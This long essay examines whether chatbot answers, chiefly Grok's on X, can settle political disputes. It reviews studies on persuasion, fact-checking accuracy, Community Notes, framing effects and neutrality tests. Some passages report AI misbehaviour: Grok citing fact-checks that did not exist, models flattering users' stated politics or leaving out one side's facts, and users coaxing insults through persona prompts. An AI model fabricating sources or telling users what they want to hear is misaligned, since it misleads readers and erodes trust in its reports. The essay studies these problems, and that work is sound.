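The most direct test of over-trust keeps the message the same and changes who people think wrote it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, did this with 955 people, each of whom described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. GPT-4o then argued against it. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to an expert. The conversation lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 10 points out of 100 and in the other beliefs by about 5. Who participants thought they were talking to made no significant difference for either kind of belief, and neither did giving the model a more human manner.

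The deception only partly worked. Among people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner as if it were human, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. The experiment also compared an AI with an expert, and the two labels may carry similar authority, both more than an ordinary stranger would have. Comparing an AI with a stranger would be closer to an argument on X, where people who don't quote Grok usually speak for themselves.

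Boissin and colleagues mention a working paper by Natasha Goel and colleagues that found AI-written corrections of false claims were more persuasive when people believed a human expert had written them. According to DiGiuseppe and Robison, Goel's team also asked participants how neutral they thought AI was. The team didn't vary that belief experimentally, so people who thought AI was neutral may have differed from the others in many other ways.

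In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a conspiracy theory about Covid with a chatbot. Some knew it was a chatbot, and others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Ballot and colleagues expected the chatbot to be more effective when people knew what it was, because they would feel less need to save face in front of a machine and would see it as more neutral. This reasoning is close to the argument for using a chatbot as a referee.

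Belief fell less when the partner was labelled an AI (about 7 points) than when it was labelled human (about 13), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and as more of a threat to their freedom and dignity. In the researchers' analysis, the difference in perceived neutrality accounted for much of the gap in persuasion. But participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made their partner seem more neutral.

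A bigger problem with the comparison is that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that they had been talking to a human. That was about a third of the group, judging by the published statistics. People who notice a deception may be harder to persuade, and the AI-label group lost nobody for that reason. If none of those 87 had changed their minds, the average fall in the human-label group would have been about 9 points, not far above the 7 points in the AI-label group. Such an extreme case is unlikely, because the excluded participants were similar to the rest in age, education and initial belief, but the true advantage of the human label is probably smaller than the published one.

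Even so, these results could be evidence that the AI label helps only if the sample were biased in a strange way. Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their findings differ from those of Boissin and colleagues. People may be warier of AI on health, which affects them personally, and they may have grown more suspicious of chatbots over time.

Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, reports a contrary result. She showed 1,450 Republicans invented social media posts endorsing real statements by Trump, most of which were false. Some posts carried a correction from an AI system, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes, and others had none. Participants could react, repost or comment, as on a real platform.

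Across all the labels, corrections reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. AI labels worked best and reliably did better than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no dependable effect. These Republicans were reading corrections of their own president. If people accepted only welcome answers, the corrections would have had no effect, or perhaps increased engagement out of defiance.

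The effect is small, however, and Hegemann's measure counted any reaction as engagement, even an angry comment on a false post. Reputation could also explain her result. Many Republicans regard professional fact-checkers as political opponents. An unnamed AI doesn't have that reputation, so it may have done better without anyone believing that machines are objective. The advantage might have disappeared if the label had named an assistant that Republicans distrust. Hegemann notes that an experiment published in 2020 found that AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information, another sign that reactions to "AI" can vary.

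### When an opponent quotes the answer

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the chatbot's answer or the participants asked for it themselves. None involved a human opponent quoting a chatbot to win an argument, as happens on X. People in that situation also have a good reason to reject the answer, because they know their opponent chose it.

Suppose an assistant supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. A single supportive answer is then four times as likely if the claim is true. Now suppose an opponent asks up to three times and posts a screenshot of any answer that helps. If the errors are independent, the opponent will get a supportive answer 99% of the time for a true claim and 49% of the time for a false one, so the screenshot is only about twice as likely if the claim is true. Readers who can't tell how many times the opponent asked, or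 how they worded the question, should give the screenshot less weight than an answer they got themselves.

A public reply to a tag is better evidence than a screenshot in this respect, because everyone can see the question. But the opponent can still choose which posts to ask about and leave out earlier answers.

Researchers could study this by pairing people who disagree and having one of them post a correction. They could randomly attribute the same correction to its author, to an unnamed chatbot, or to an assistant associated with either the reader's party or the other party. They would then record what the opponent replied in public and believed in private, and what undecided readers believed.

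If people over-trust chatbots, the unnamed chatbot should do better than the human author with all of these people. If they use chatbots selectively, opponents should care mainly about which side the assistant seems to be on, and the friendly brand should help most. The private measure is important because what people say in public could differ from what they believe. Someone who writes "Grok is a joke" may be less sure of their position an hour later. Freeman's replies to Grok, for instance, show only what he was willing to say in front of 1.5 million followers.

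### What each result favours

Over-trust and selective use are not exclusive, and the experiments support them at different points.

| Study | What the result favours |
|---|---|
| *‘Just like I thought’* | Selective use, though the officers' intuitions may have been well informed |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Selective use by brand; the persuasion that survived the warnings counts against its strong form |
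| Renault and colleagues | Selective use for Grok; no sign of it for Perplexity |
| He and colleagues | Selective use in choosing a bot, but mostly not in responding to it |
| Boissin and colleagues | Neither; the content did the work |
| Ballot and colleagues | Against over-trust, since the AI label seems to have reduced persuasion |
| Hegemann | Over-trust, weakly; an unnamed AI may simply have had no political reputation |

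The evidence that people select what suits them is strongest when they decide which assistant to consult and how far to trust its brand. It is much weaker once they are reading an answer, when even partisans tend to move towards a well-argued case. The least supported idea is that people accept an answer simply because it is labelled as coming from a machine. In these experiments, the label sometimes increased acceptance, sometimes reduced it and sometimes had no effect.

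## Whether the answers are reliable enough to settle a dispute

People tend to move towards a chatbot's answer after reading it. In He and colleagues' experiments, a wrong answer moved them about as far as a right one, so it matters a lot how often the answers are right.

The best measurement comes from Renault and colleagues, who compared Grok's verdicts on posts from X with those of professional fact-checkers. Their figures have changed between versions of the paper. The newest, as cited by Wack and Warren, are from September 2026.

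| Version | Posts compared | Grok agrees with a fact-checker | Fact-checkers agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

In the February version, Grok looked clearly worse than a human fact-checker. The September version used nearly twice as many posts, and the gap shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4. A 4.7-point fall in agreement among the humans contributed more to this than the 3.4-point rise in Grok's figure. Chance can easily move a figure based on 100 posts by five points, so the newer numbers deserve more weight. Grok's September figure is specifically for the model Grok-3, but Wack and Warren don't say whether it describes the bot on X or the model queried through xAI's developer interface. In the February version, Grok models queried through the interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot did.

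No assistant could agree with these fact-checkers all the time, because the fact-checkers often disagreed with each other. Suppose the only verdicts are true and false, and each fact-checker independently picks the better-supported one with the same probability. For two of them to agree 59.3% of the time, that probability must be about 72%. An assistant that always picked the better-supported verdict would then match any one fact-checker on only 72% of posts. So an assistant that scored 59.3% would be about as good as one more fact-checker, and the highest possible score is somewhere above 70%.

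An assistant can match the agreement rate between human fact-checkers and still make worse mistakes than they do, because the rate counts every disagreement equally. Two fact-checkers might disagree about whether a misleading statistic is false or just lacks context. An assistant might rate that statistic as one of them did, but mistake video game footage for footage of a war.

Assistants also disagree with each other. In Renault and colleagues' February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one said true and the other false, so someone who dislikes Grok's verdict has about a one in seven chance of getting the opposite from Perplexity. Wack and Warren gave Perplexity's Sonar model a sample of the posts that Grok had ruled on in early 2026. Where Sonar could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80%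 of its "false" ones. In both studies, the assistants contradicted each other about one time in five when both gave a true-or-false verdict.

*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes a much larger test. Researchers asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict how the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the models need someone to select the evidence for them, even when they can reason at length and search the web. This is a problem for people who tag Grok, because they want it to find the evidence for them.

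### Compared with Community Notes

Community Notes covers far fewer posts than Grok does. In Wack and Warren's sample, 84.4% of the posts that people had asked Grok about had no note, not even a draft. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a visible note.

Readers also can't learn from Community Notes that a post is accurate. Contributors may write a note confirming a post, but X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in this sample, and X displayed none of them, although raters marked these notes helpful more often than the critical ones. Grok's verdicts on the same posts were split almost evenly between true and false. If those verdicts are roughly right, the doubter is wrong in about half of these disputes, and of the two systems, only Grok can publicly confirm the disputed post. Professional fact-checkers rarely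 confirm claims either. Wack and Warren found that 8% of verdicts across 39 organisations were "true".

When a chatbot and Community Notes both rule on a post, they usually agree. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites the first version of Renault and colleagues' paper, in which Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had judged misleading. Wack and Warren's figures imply about 19% for Grok in 2026. In over a third of those cases, the note objected to the framing, missing context or a detail but did not dispute the central claim, so Grok directly contradicted the note on about 12% of the posts.

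Some of this agreement may not be independent, since Grok can read the notes. Only 5.7% of the posts with a visible note already had one when somebody first asked Grok, so it can't usually have copied a published note. But Grok also reads drafts, and at least once it repeated a false claim from one. In October 2025 the news channel MSNBC posted a clip of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston, and somebody proposed a note saying that the footage was from 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the note was wrong and X's system never approved it, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted tweet on it. Grok repeated the claim and referred to "multiple fact-checks" that didn't exist, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. Two days later it gave the right date.

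X has also let AI accounts write notes since late 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that these go through the same human rating as any other note. Grok posts its replies without any such check.

Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. The publication Indicator reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who compared Community Notes activity in the three months after Grok's launch with the earlier trend. Requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell. The comparison can't rule out other causes, but if the effect is real, Grok is reducing the supply of notes that improve its own answers. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers, who saw AI and Community Notes as aids to professional checking, not replacements for it. Fact-checkers have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but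 the record in breaking news supports it.

### Breaking news

Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that language models have no existing information about what is happening right now. Web search only partly fixes this, because there may be little reliable material to find in the first hours of an event.

The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 gave an early example. An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, got over 6.8 million views, and the user who posted it dared people to check it with Grok. DFRLab collected 312 of Grok's answers about the video. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of them confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Others denied it or placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also described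 captions that weren't in the video.

A minute or so after the note appeared, Grok began citing it and its answers improved, though a few still called the footage real. Grok also made errors about another fake video, of collapsing buildings, because it relied on accurate reports from outlets such as CNN and CBS that Iran had struck Israel. Those reports made a fake strike look plausible. Grok did better with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently replied that it could not verify this.

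The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a more systematic test in February 2026. Its reporters asked several assistants a neutrally worded question about a claim shortly before publishing an article on it, and again after publication. The models were ChatGPT 5, Grok 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. It lists each claim once even when several models got it wrong, so there were more than 39 wrong answers.

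Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned pictures or videos. Grok mistook an AI-generated image of burning Jewish charity ambulances in north London for a photograph, and said a fire near Glasgow's central station was in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also said the Glasgow fire was in Tel Aviv, and it named the street and gave the date of the supposed original post. A reader would normally take such detail as a sign that somebody had checked.

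Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so nobody can work out an error rate. It also chose claims that its reporters were about to check, most of them false or misleading. That makes the test harder than a random sample of questions would be, but these are the claims that people argue about.

OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and gave ChatGPT links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google tried them after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, and by then Gemini could find Full Fact articles debunking many of the claims. A fair test of a newer model would use claims that nobody has checked yet. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the trial, appears in seven of the 33 early errors and Grok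 in 23. The choice of model may therefore matter a good deal, though Full Fact doesn't say whether every model answered every question.

Chatbots often corrected their answers after Full Fact published a fact-check. All the models that had said a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window was real later corrected themselves, and others cited Full Fact's articles when they changed their answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes something similar in this year's Middle East war, when Grok sometimes missed manipulated images and sometimes answered correctly by citing professional fact-checkers. So assistants are often good at passing on an existing fact-check, but people in an argument tend to ask before one exists.

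Mantzarlis considers Grok's assessments more right than wrong at scale but strongly advises against trusting a single one about fast-moving news or images of conflict. These views are compatible because a researcher looking for dubious posts can tolerate a fair number of errors, while a person in an argument is relying on one answer.

### How the question changes the answer

The Quint, a news site, describes a dispute over a comparison of the Indian states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu, based on a survey of schooling. Grok supported the original post, saying there was "no agenda, just numbers talking". A user asked Perplexity, which agreed. Another user changed the question, and Perplexity's answer changed too. A third gave it more context, and it explained why using this survey to compare the two states directly might mislead. The numbers may have been right, but the users were arguing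 about what they showed, and each prompt was a different version of that question.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Ten models answered pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven models that anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three commercial models. Most of the commercial models' reversals came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in at most 0.9%. When the three commercial models answered in their own words, as they would in a real conversation, the rate was only 1.2%.

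Building an assumption into the question had a larger effect. For example, a question about immigration might first mention economic growth or pressure on public services. Across all ten models, opposite assumptions moved the answers apart by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms. Some of this is reasonable, because a person who hears about pressure on public services will talk about public services too. But a screenshot that leaves out the question can make the answer look like a general verdict on immigration.

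Users can also change the answer by saying who they are. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to 14–43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%. The second change is smaller partly because the answers were already closer to those of Democrats on most questions.

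More recent models still change their answers depending on the user's politics. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, the answers of Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna shifted by 0.61 and 0.68 points between a liberal user and a conservative one. Those of the downloadable models shifted by 0.83 to 1.48 points. A user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

These experiments mostly asked for opinions, so they don't show that an assistant will misreport a fact such as the inflation rate to suit a user's politics. But it may change which facts it mentions. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models short news items that contained evidence for both sides. When users added their own opinion, the share of answers that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28%, and the share that treated one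 position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38%. Other AI models did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain. Such an answer may contain nothing false, and a reader who sees only the answer can't tell what is missing.

Models vary a lot in what sways them. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the models that moved most when given a description of the user's political group tended to move least when the user stated an opinion. One of them, Kimi K2.5, moved away from the user's opinion. A company that tests its assistant only with users who state an opinion could miss most of the problem.

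Sycophancy seems to affect Grok's public replies less, and Mei and colleagues saw little of it there. This may be partly because users who ask only "is this true?" give Grok no opinion to agree with. But Migliarini and colleagues found that users could get offensive replies from Grok just by giving it a persona or writing in the tone they wanted back. People who use Grok to attack someone can therefore often get it to insult that person, even if they can't get it to agree with them.

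### Replaying the Sanders interview

Claude's change of mind in the Sanders interview looks like sycophancy, and people have tried to find out whether it was. Sanders asked about a moratorium on new data centres. Claude first said there were real trade-offs and that strict rules on data might work better. Sanders replied that the companies' political spending would block such rules. Claude answered, "You're absolutely right, Senator," according to Techdirt's transcript, and called its earlier view naive.

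The blog Cora7, whose post Claude drafted and a human reviewed, fed the transcript up to that point to two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, three times each. All six replies switched to supporting a moratorium, though none used the word "naive", so the reversal was not a fluke. It still isn't clear that it was sycophancy, because Sanders had given a reason, and if lobbying really will block the alternative, that favours a moratorium. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to try objecting without a reason, and also try giving an equally good reason against a moratorium. If Claude gave way every time, it would be agreeing with the person rather than the argument.

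These replays kept Sanders as the questioner. Techdirt's author interviewed Claude from the opposite angle and got answers that criticised the video, but he changed the questions and told Claude what he was trying to show. A commenter on Schneier's blog pushed back on the interview while posing as the conservative writer William F. Buckley, and reported only that the results were "illuminating". Like the user who posed as Trump, they changed too much or recorded too little. A proper test, which would take an afternoon, would be to ask the same model Sanders's exact questions many times, change only the questioner's name and party, and publish every answer.

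### Choosing which answer to show

Extending the earlier example of an opponent who asks up to three times shows how quickly a screenshot loses its value.

The assistant in that example supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. The second figure is realistic, given how often Grok called posts true when Community Notes had judged them misleading. Suppose a reader initially thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false. If the quoter asked only once and would have shown any answer, a supportive answer raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%.

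The quoter might instead ask five times and show one supportive answer, if there is one. For a true claim, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. For a false claim, it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%. When a supportive answer is shown, the probability that the claim is true is therefore 99.97 / (99.97 + 67.2), or only about 60%.

| Times the quoter may ask | Chance of a supportive answer if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability that the claim is true, given one supportive screenshot |
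|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 67.2% | 60% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89.3% | 53% |

The screenshot looks the same in every row, so readers who assume the quoter asked once will be much too confident if the quoter asked ten times. The hidden answers matter even more than the table suggests, because if the quoter asked five times and admitted that the other four went against the claim, the probability would fall below 2%.

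The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If an assistant always gave the same answer, asking again would not help the quoter, and the probability would stay at 80%. Real assistants are somewhere in between. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues repeated multiple-choice questions five times, all but one of the models rarely gave conflicting answers, but free-text answers varied more. Quoters can also reword the question or switch to another assistant, which makes the answers less alike. The calculation also assumes that the reader knows how many times the quoter was willing to ask, but the reader usually has to guess.

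Thirty-one percent of Grok's answers confirmed the fake airport video as real. If the answers were independent, someone who asked five times would have had about an 84% chance of getting at least one confirmation to post. People didn't have to ask Grok themselves, because its contradictory replies were already public and anyone could link to the one they liked.

### What an answer can settle

An assistant's answer can help settle a dispute about something already on record, such as what a bill says, how a senator voted or whether a familiar rumour is false. Martel told Glauser that AI can be very helpful with well-debunked conspiracy theories and often-repeated myths. In these cases the assistant is mostly a quick way to find a document, and the document should end the argument. An answer is much weaker evidence about footage from this morning, or about a comparison that depends on which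 figures someone chooses. It can't settle what a country ought to do about immigration, although it can correct some of the facts people cite in that debate.

The source is therefore the most useful thing someone quoting a chatbot can show, but often the answer doesn't give one. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers to verification requests named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence at all.

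Readers also need the full prompt, including anything the user said earlier about their politics or what they wanted to hear. They need to know the model's name and version and whether it could search the web, because answers from Grok on X and from Grok through a developer interface matched fact-checkers' verdicts at different rates. They also need the date of the answer, and during a war the hour, because Grok's answers about the airport changed within a minute of the Community Note.

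A reader can't see any earlier attempts that the quoter discarded. The simplest remedy is to ask the chatbot the question again in neutral words, and then as an opponent would put it. If the answer stays the same and its sources support it, the quoter probably didn't need repeated attempts to get it.

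## Whether an answer to a political question can be neutral

An answer can cite real documents, stay the same when someone rewords the question, and still favour one side. If a user asks whether voters should have to show photo identification, an assistant has to make several choices, each of which makes somebody's case look a little stronger. It could accurately begin with cases of fraud or with citizens who own no identification, and it could write "election security" or "voting restrictions". It also has to pick whose research to cite and which positions to mention, such as the view that the state should give everyone a free identity card.

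### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can avoid taking a position. They say neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. The midpoint between left and right isn't neutral, because moderate views are political too. Saying nothing doesn't help, since inaction favours whoever is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that an answer was neutral anyway, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are partly hidden.

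The point about moderates is a good objection to an assistant that gives centrist opinions. It is weaker against one that describes several positions and endorses none, although that assistant must still decide which positions are reasonable. The point about inaction depends on what inaction is compared with. An assistant that refuses to recommend a candidate leaves a famous incumbent's advantage in place but didn't create it.

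The last step overlooks that outsiders can swap the parties' names in a question and compare the replies, even if they don't know a company's intentions and can't predict an election. The argument therefore shows that no answer is neutral in every sense, but not that all answers are equally slanted. Fisher and colleagues accept this. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways to approximate it.

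Four of the eight approaches to neutrality apply to a single reply. The assistant can refuse, answer a related question instead, set out all the reasonable views, or take a side and label the reply as slanted. Three others apply to the whole system, which can treat all users alike, mirror each user's politics, or come with a published account of its biases. The eighth is a market of assistants with different leanings.

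Some of these approaches conflict. Fisher and colleagues write the rule of treating users alike as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the model M should answer question x in about the same way whether it has information K or L about the user. A model designed to mirror its users breaks this rule. Mirroring may be fair to each user separately, but two opponents who consult such a model will both get support for their views. A varied market has a similar weakness if people use their own side's assistant, as most of He and colleagues' participants did when they could choose. Refusal works only if the assistant applies it evenly, because an assistant that jokes about one party's leader but not the other's is taking a side.

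The reply to the impossibility argument therefore succeeds only for a modest kind of neutrality. For someone quoting an answer to an opponent, the useful approximations of neutrality are equal treatment, a fair list of views and disclosure. But Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so giving each side equal space could mean including worse evidence. Applying the same standard of evidence to both sides avoids this.

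### Questionnaires

Researchers first measured slant by giving models political quizzes. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which turns agreement with a list of statements into a position on an economic and a social axis. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), several studies using such tests placed the major models on the libertarian left.

But these positions are unstable. The review describes work in which scores shifted a lot with the format of the answers. Another study corrected for models' tendency to pick an option based on its position in the list, and found that the remaining political answers could be statistically random. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that a single run through the Political Compass is unreliable, partly because the economic axis has only 18 questions. The language of the test was one of the largest influences,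 so the same model can seem to have different politics in different languages.

Törnberg and Schimmel showed that models move towards the apparent politics of the person asking, and they compare this to the way people give different answers to different interviewers. Before they added any cue about the asker's politics, all six models leaned left on all three tests, so the lean isn't specific to one test. But its size, and sometimes its direction, depends on the test, as *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) concludes.

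Quizzes also make a model choose between political positions, which users rarely ask it to do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude, while about 5.75% touched on politics or social issues. A model that leans left when forced to choose might still summarize a tax bill fairly.

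*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the more basic objection that if nobody can define political neutrality, nobody can define bias as a departure from it. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing one definition, stating it, and measuring departures from it.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic defines neutrality as helping both sides equally well. It tests this by giving a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as for essays defending Democratic and Republican health policy. A grader compares the depth, engagement and evidence of the two replies. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other.

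Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applied this to six models, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic designed and ran the test, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Its own models did not come first, which is some reassurance. But Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt and GPT-5 without one, and it acknowledges that system prompts can change the scores appreciably. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 may therefore not exist in the products people use.

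GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. This shows the models apply the rules consistently, but both could still miss the same problems. The two models also differed on what counts as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

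The scores have since risen. Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, and 99% for the Claude 5.5 models in an October post, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That site, which is machine-run, could not find how many pairs or which grader Anthropic used for the 99% figure. It ran its own test of 36 pairs, and a grader from outside Anthropic passed two Claude models on 34 to 36 of them. A test that small can't confirm 99%, since a model that treated only 92% of pairs evenly would still pass all 36 about one time in twenty.

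OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a different definition, based on five faults in a reply: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, and used its own GPT-5 to grade the replies. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than the older GPT-4o and o3. Charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

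OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If politics is as common in ChatGPT as in Anthropic's sample of Claude conversations, fewer than about one in 575 political responses would show signs of bias, which is still low. However, OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation, and many people ask about politics because they want current information.

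Companies have an interest in good scores and their rivals and critics in bad ones, particularly because people find a chatbot less persuasive when warned that it favours the other party. Publishing the method helps with both problems. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a sceptic can rerun the test with a different grader.

### What outsiders find in current models

Another approach is to ask readers. In *Measuring perceived slant in large language models through user evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans of both parties judge answers to political questions. Both groups tended to see a left-wing slant, Republicans more strongly. Because Democrats saw it too, partisan resentment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, the method measures only perceived neutrality. Readers may see an accurate answer as slanted because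 they dislike the facts, and they can't notice that an argument is missing unless they already know it.

Three more recent tests date from 2026. Schaul (*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026) ran the Washington Post's test, using questions from Westwood's group and checking which side's arguments appeared in each answer. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study led by the Swedish university. The researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues, then classified each text's stance and compared it with the Swedish parties' positions. Bot Mutiny reports the results of the third test, the Convovo study, which made two models name a candidate in US midterm races.

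| Test | OpenAI's GPT | Google's Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, June | Only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question | Both sides in more than 90% of answers | Left-leaning arguments more often, on average |
| Chalmers, October | Mostly neutral and balanced | Usually near the middle of Swedish politics | Deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender |
| Convovo, October | Chose the Democrat in 97% of answers | Not included | Chose the Republican in 92% of answers |

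Each column of this table describes one company's models, but the results within a column seem inconsistent. This is partly because the political centre differs between countries, so a centrist position in Sweden may be on the left in the United States. That can't explain why GPT gave one-sided arguments in one test and balanced texts in another, but the tasks were different, and the model versions may have been too. The Swedish result is also an average over many issues, so a model could be well to the left on some and well to the right on others and still end up near the middle.

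Convovo's figures, which look the most alarming, come from forced choices and so show only the direction of a model's preference. A model that leans slightly towards one party will pick it every time, just as a strongly partisan model would. But the choices often went against local opinion. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

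Grok 4 had scored 96% on Anthropic's paired prompts a year earlier. Convovo used the later Grok 4.7, so this isn't a direct comparison, but the results are compatible. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still nearly always choose the same party when asked to name one. Anyone who cites a neutrality score should describe the task the model was given.

### Changes made by the owner

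The tests measure a model under one set of instructions, and the owner can change those instructions overnight. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised closer monitoring and began to publish the prompts.

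The changes two months later, which moved many of Grok's answers to the right, were official and harder to notice. Users know something is wrong when they ask about a baseball player's salary and get a lecture on South Africa, but if they ask about taxes and get a more conservative answer than Grok gave last week, they have no earlier answer to compare it with.

An assistant that sounds balanced also does so because of its owner's choices. Anthropic has trained Claude on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and respecting traditional values alongside more progressive views. These are a company's decisions, even though many people would think them good aims.

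### Partisan sites posing as news

Outsiders can also influence an answer by writing pages for the assistant to find. American political groups run websites that look like local newspapers, which critics call "pink slime". NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked seven chatbots about election races and published the results in Politico Magazine in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the researchers as complaining that voters get partisan talking points "in the guise of neutral news summaries".

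NewsGuard sells reliability labels for sources, so the finding helps its business. The count also measures only how often the sites were cited, not how often they changed what the answer said.

A case reported by NPR, the American public broadcaster, shows the effect on an answer more clearly. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Its source code, which few human readers look at, labelled them as news articles.

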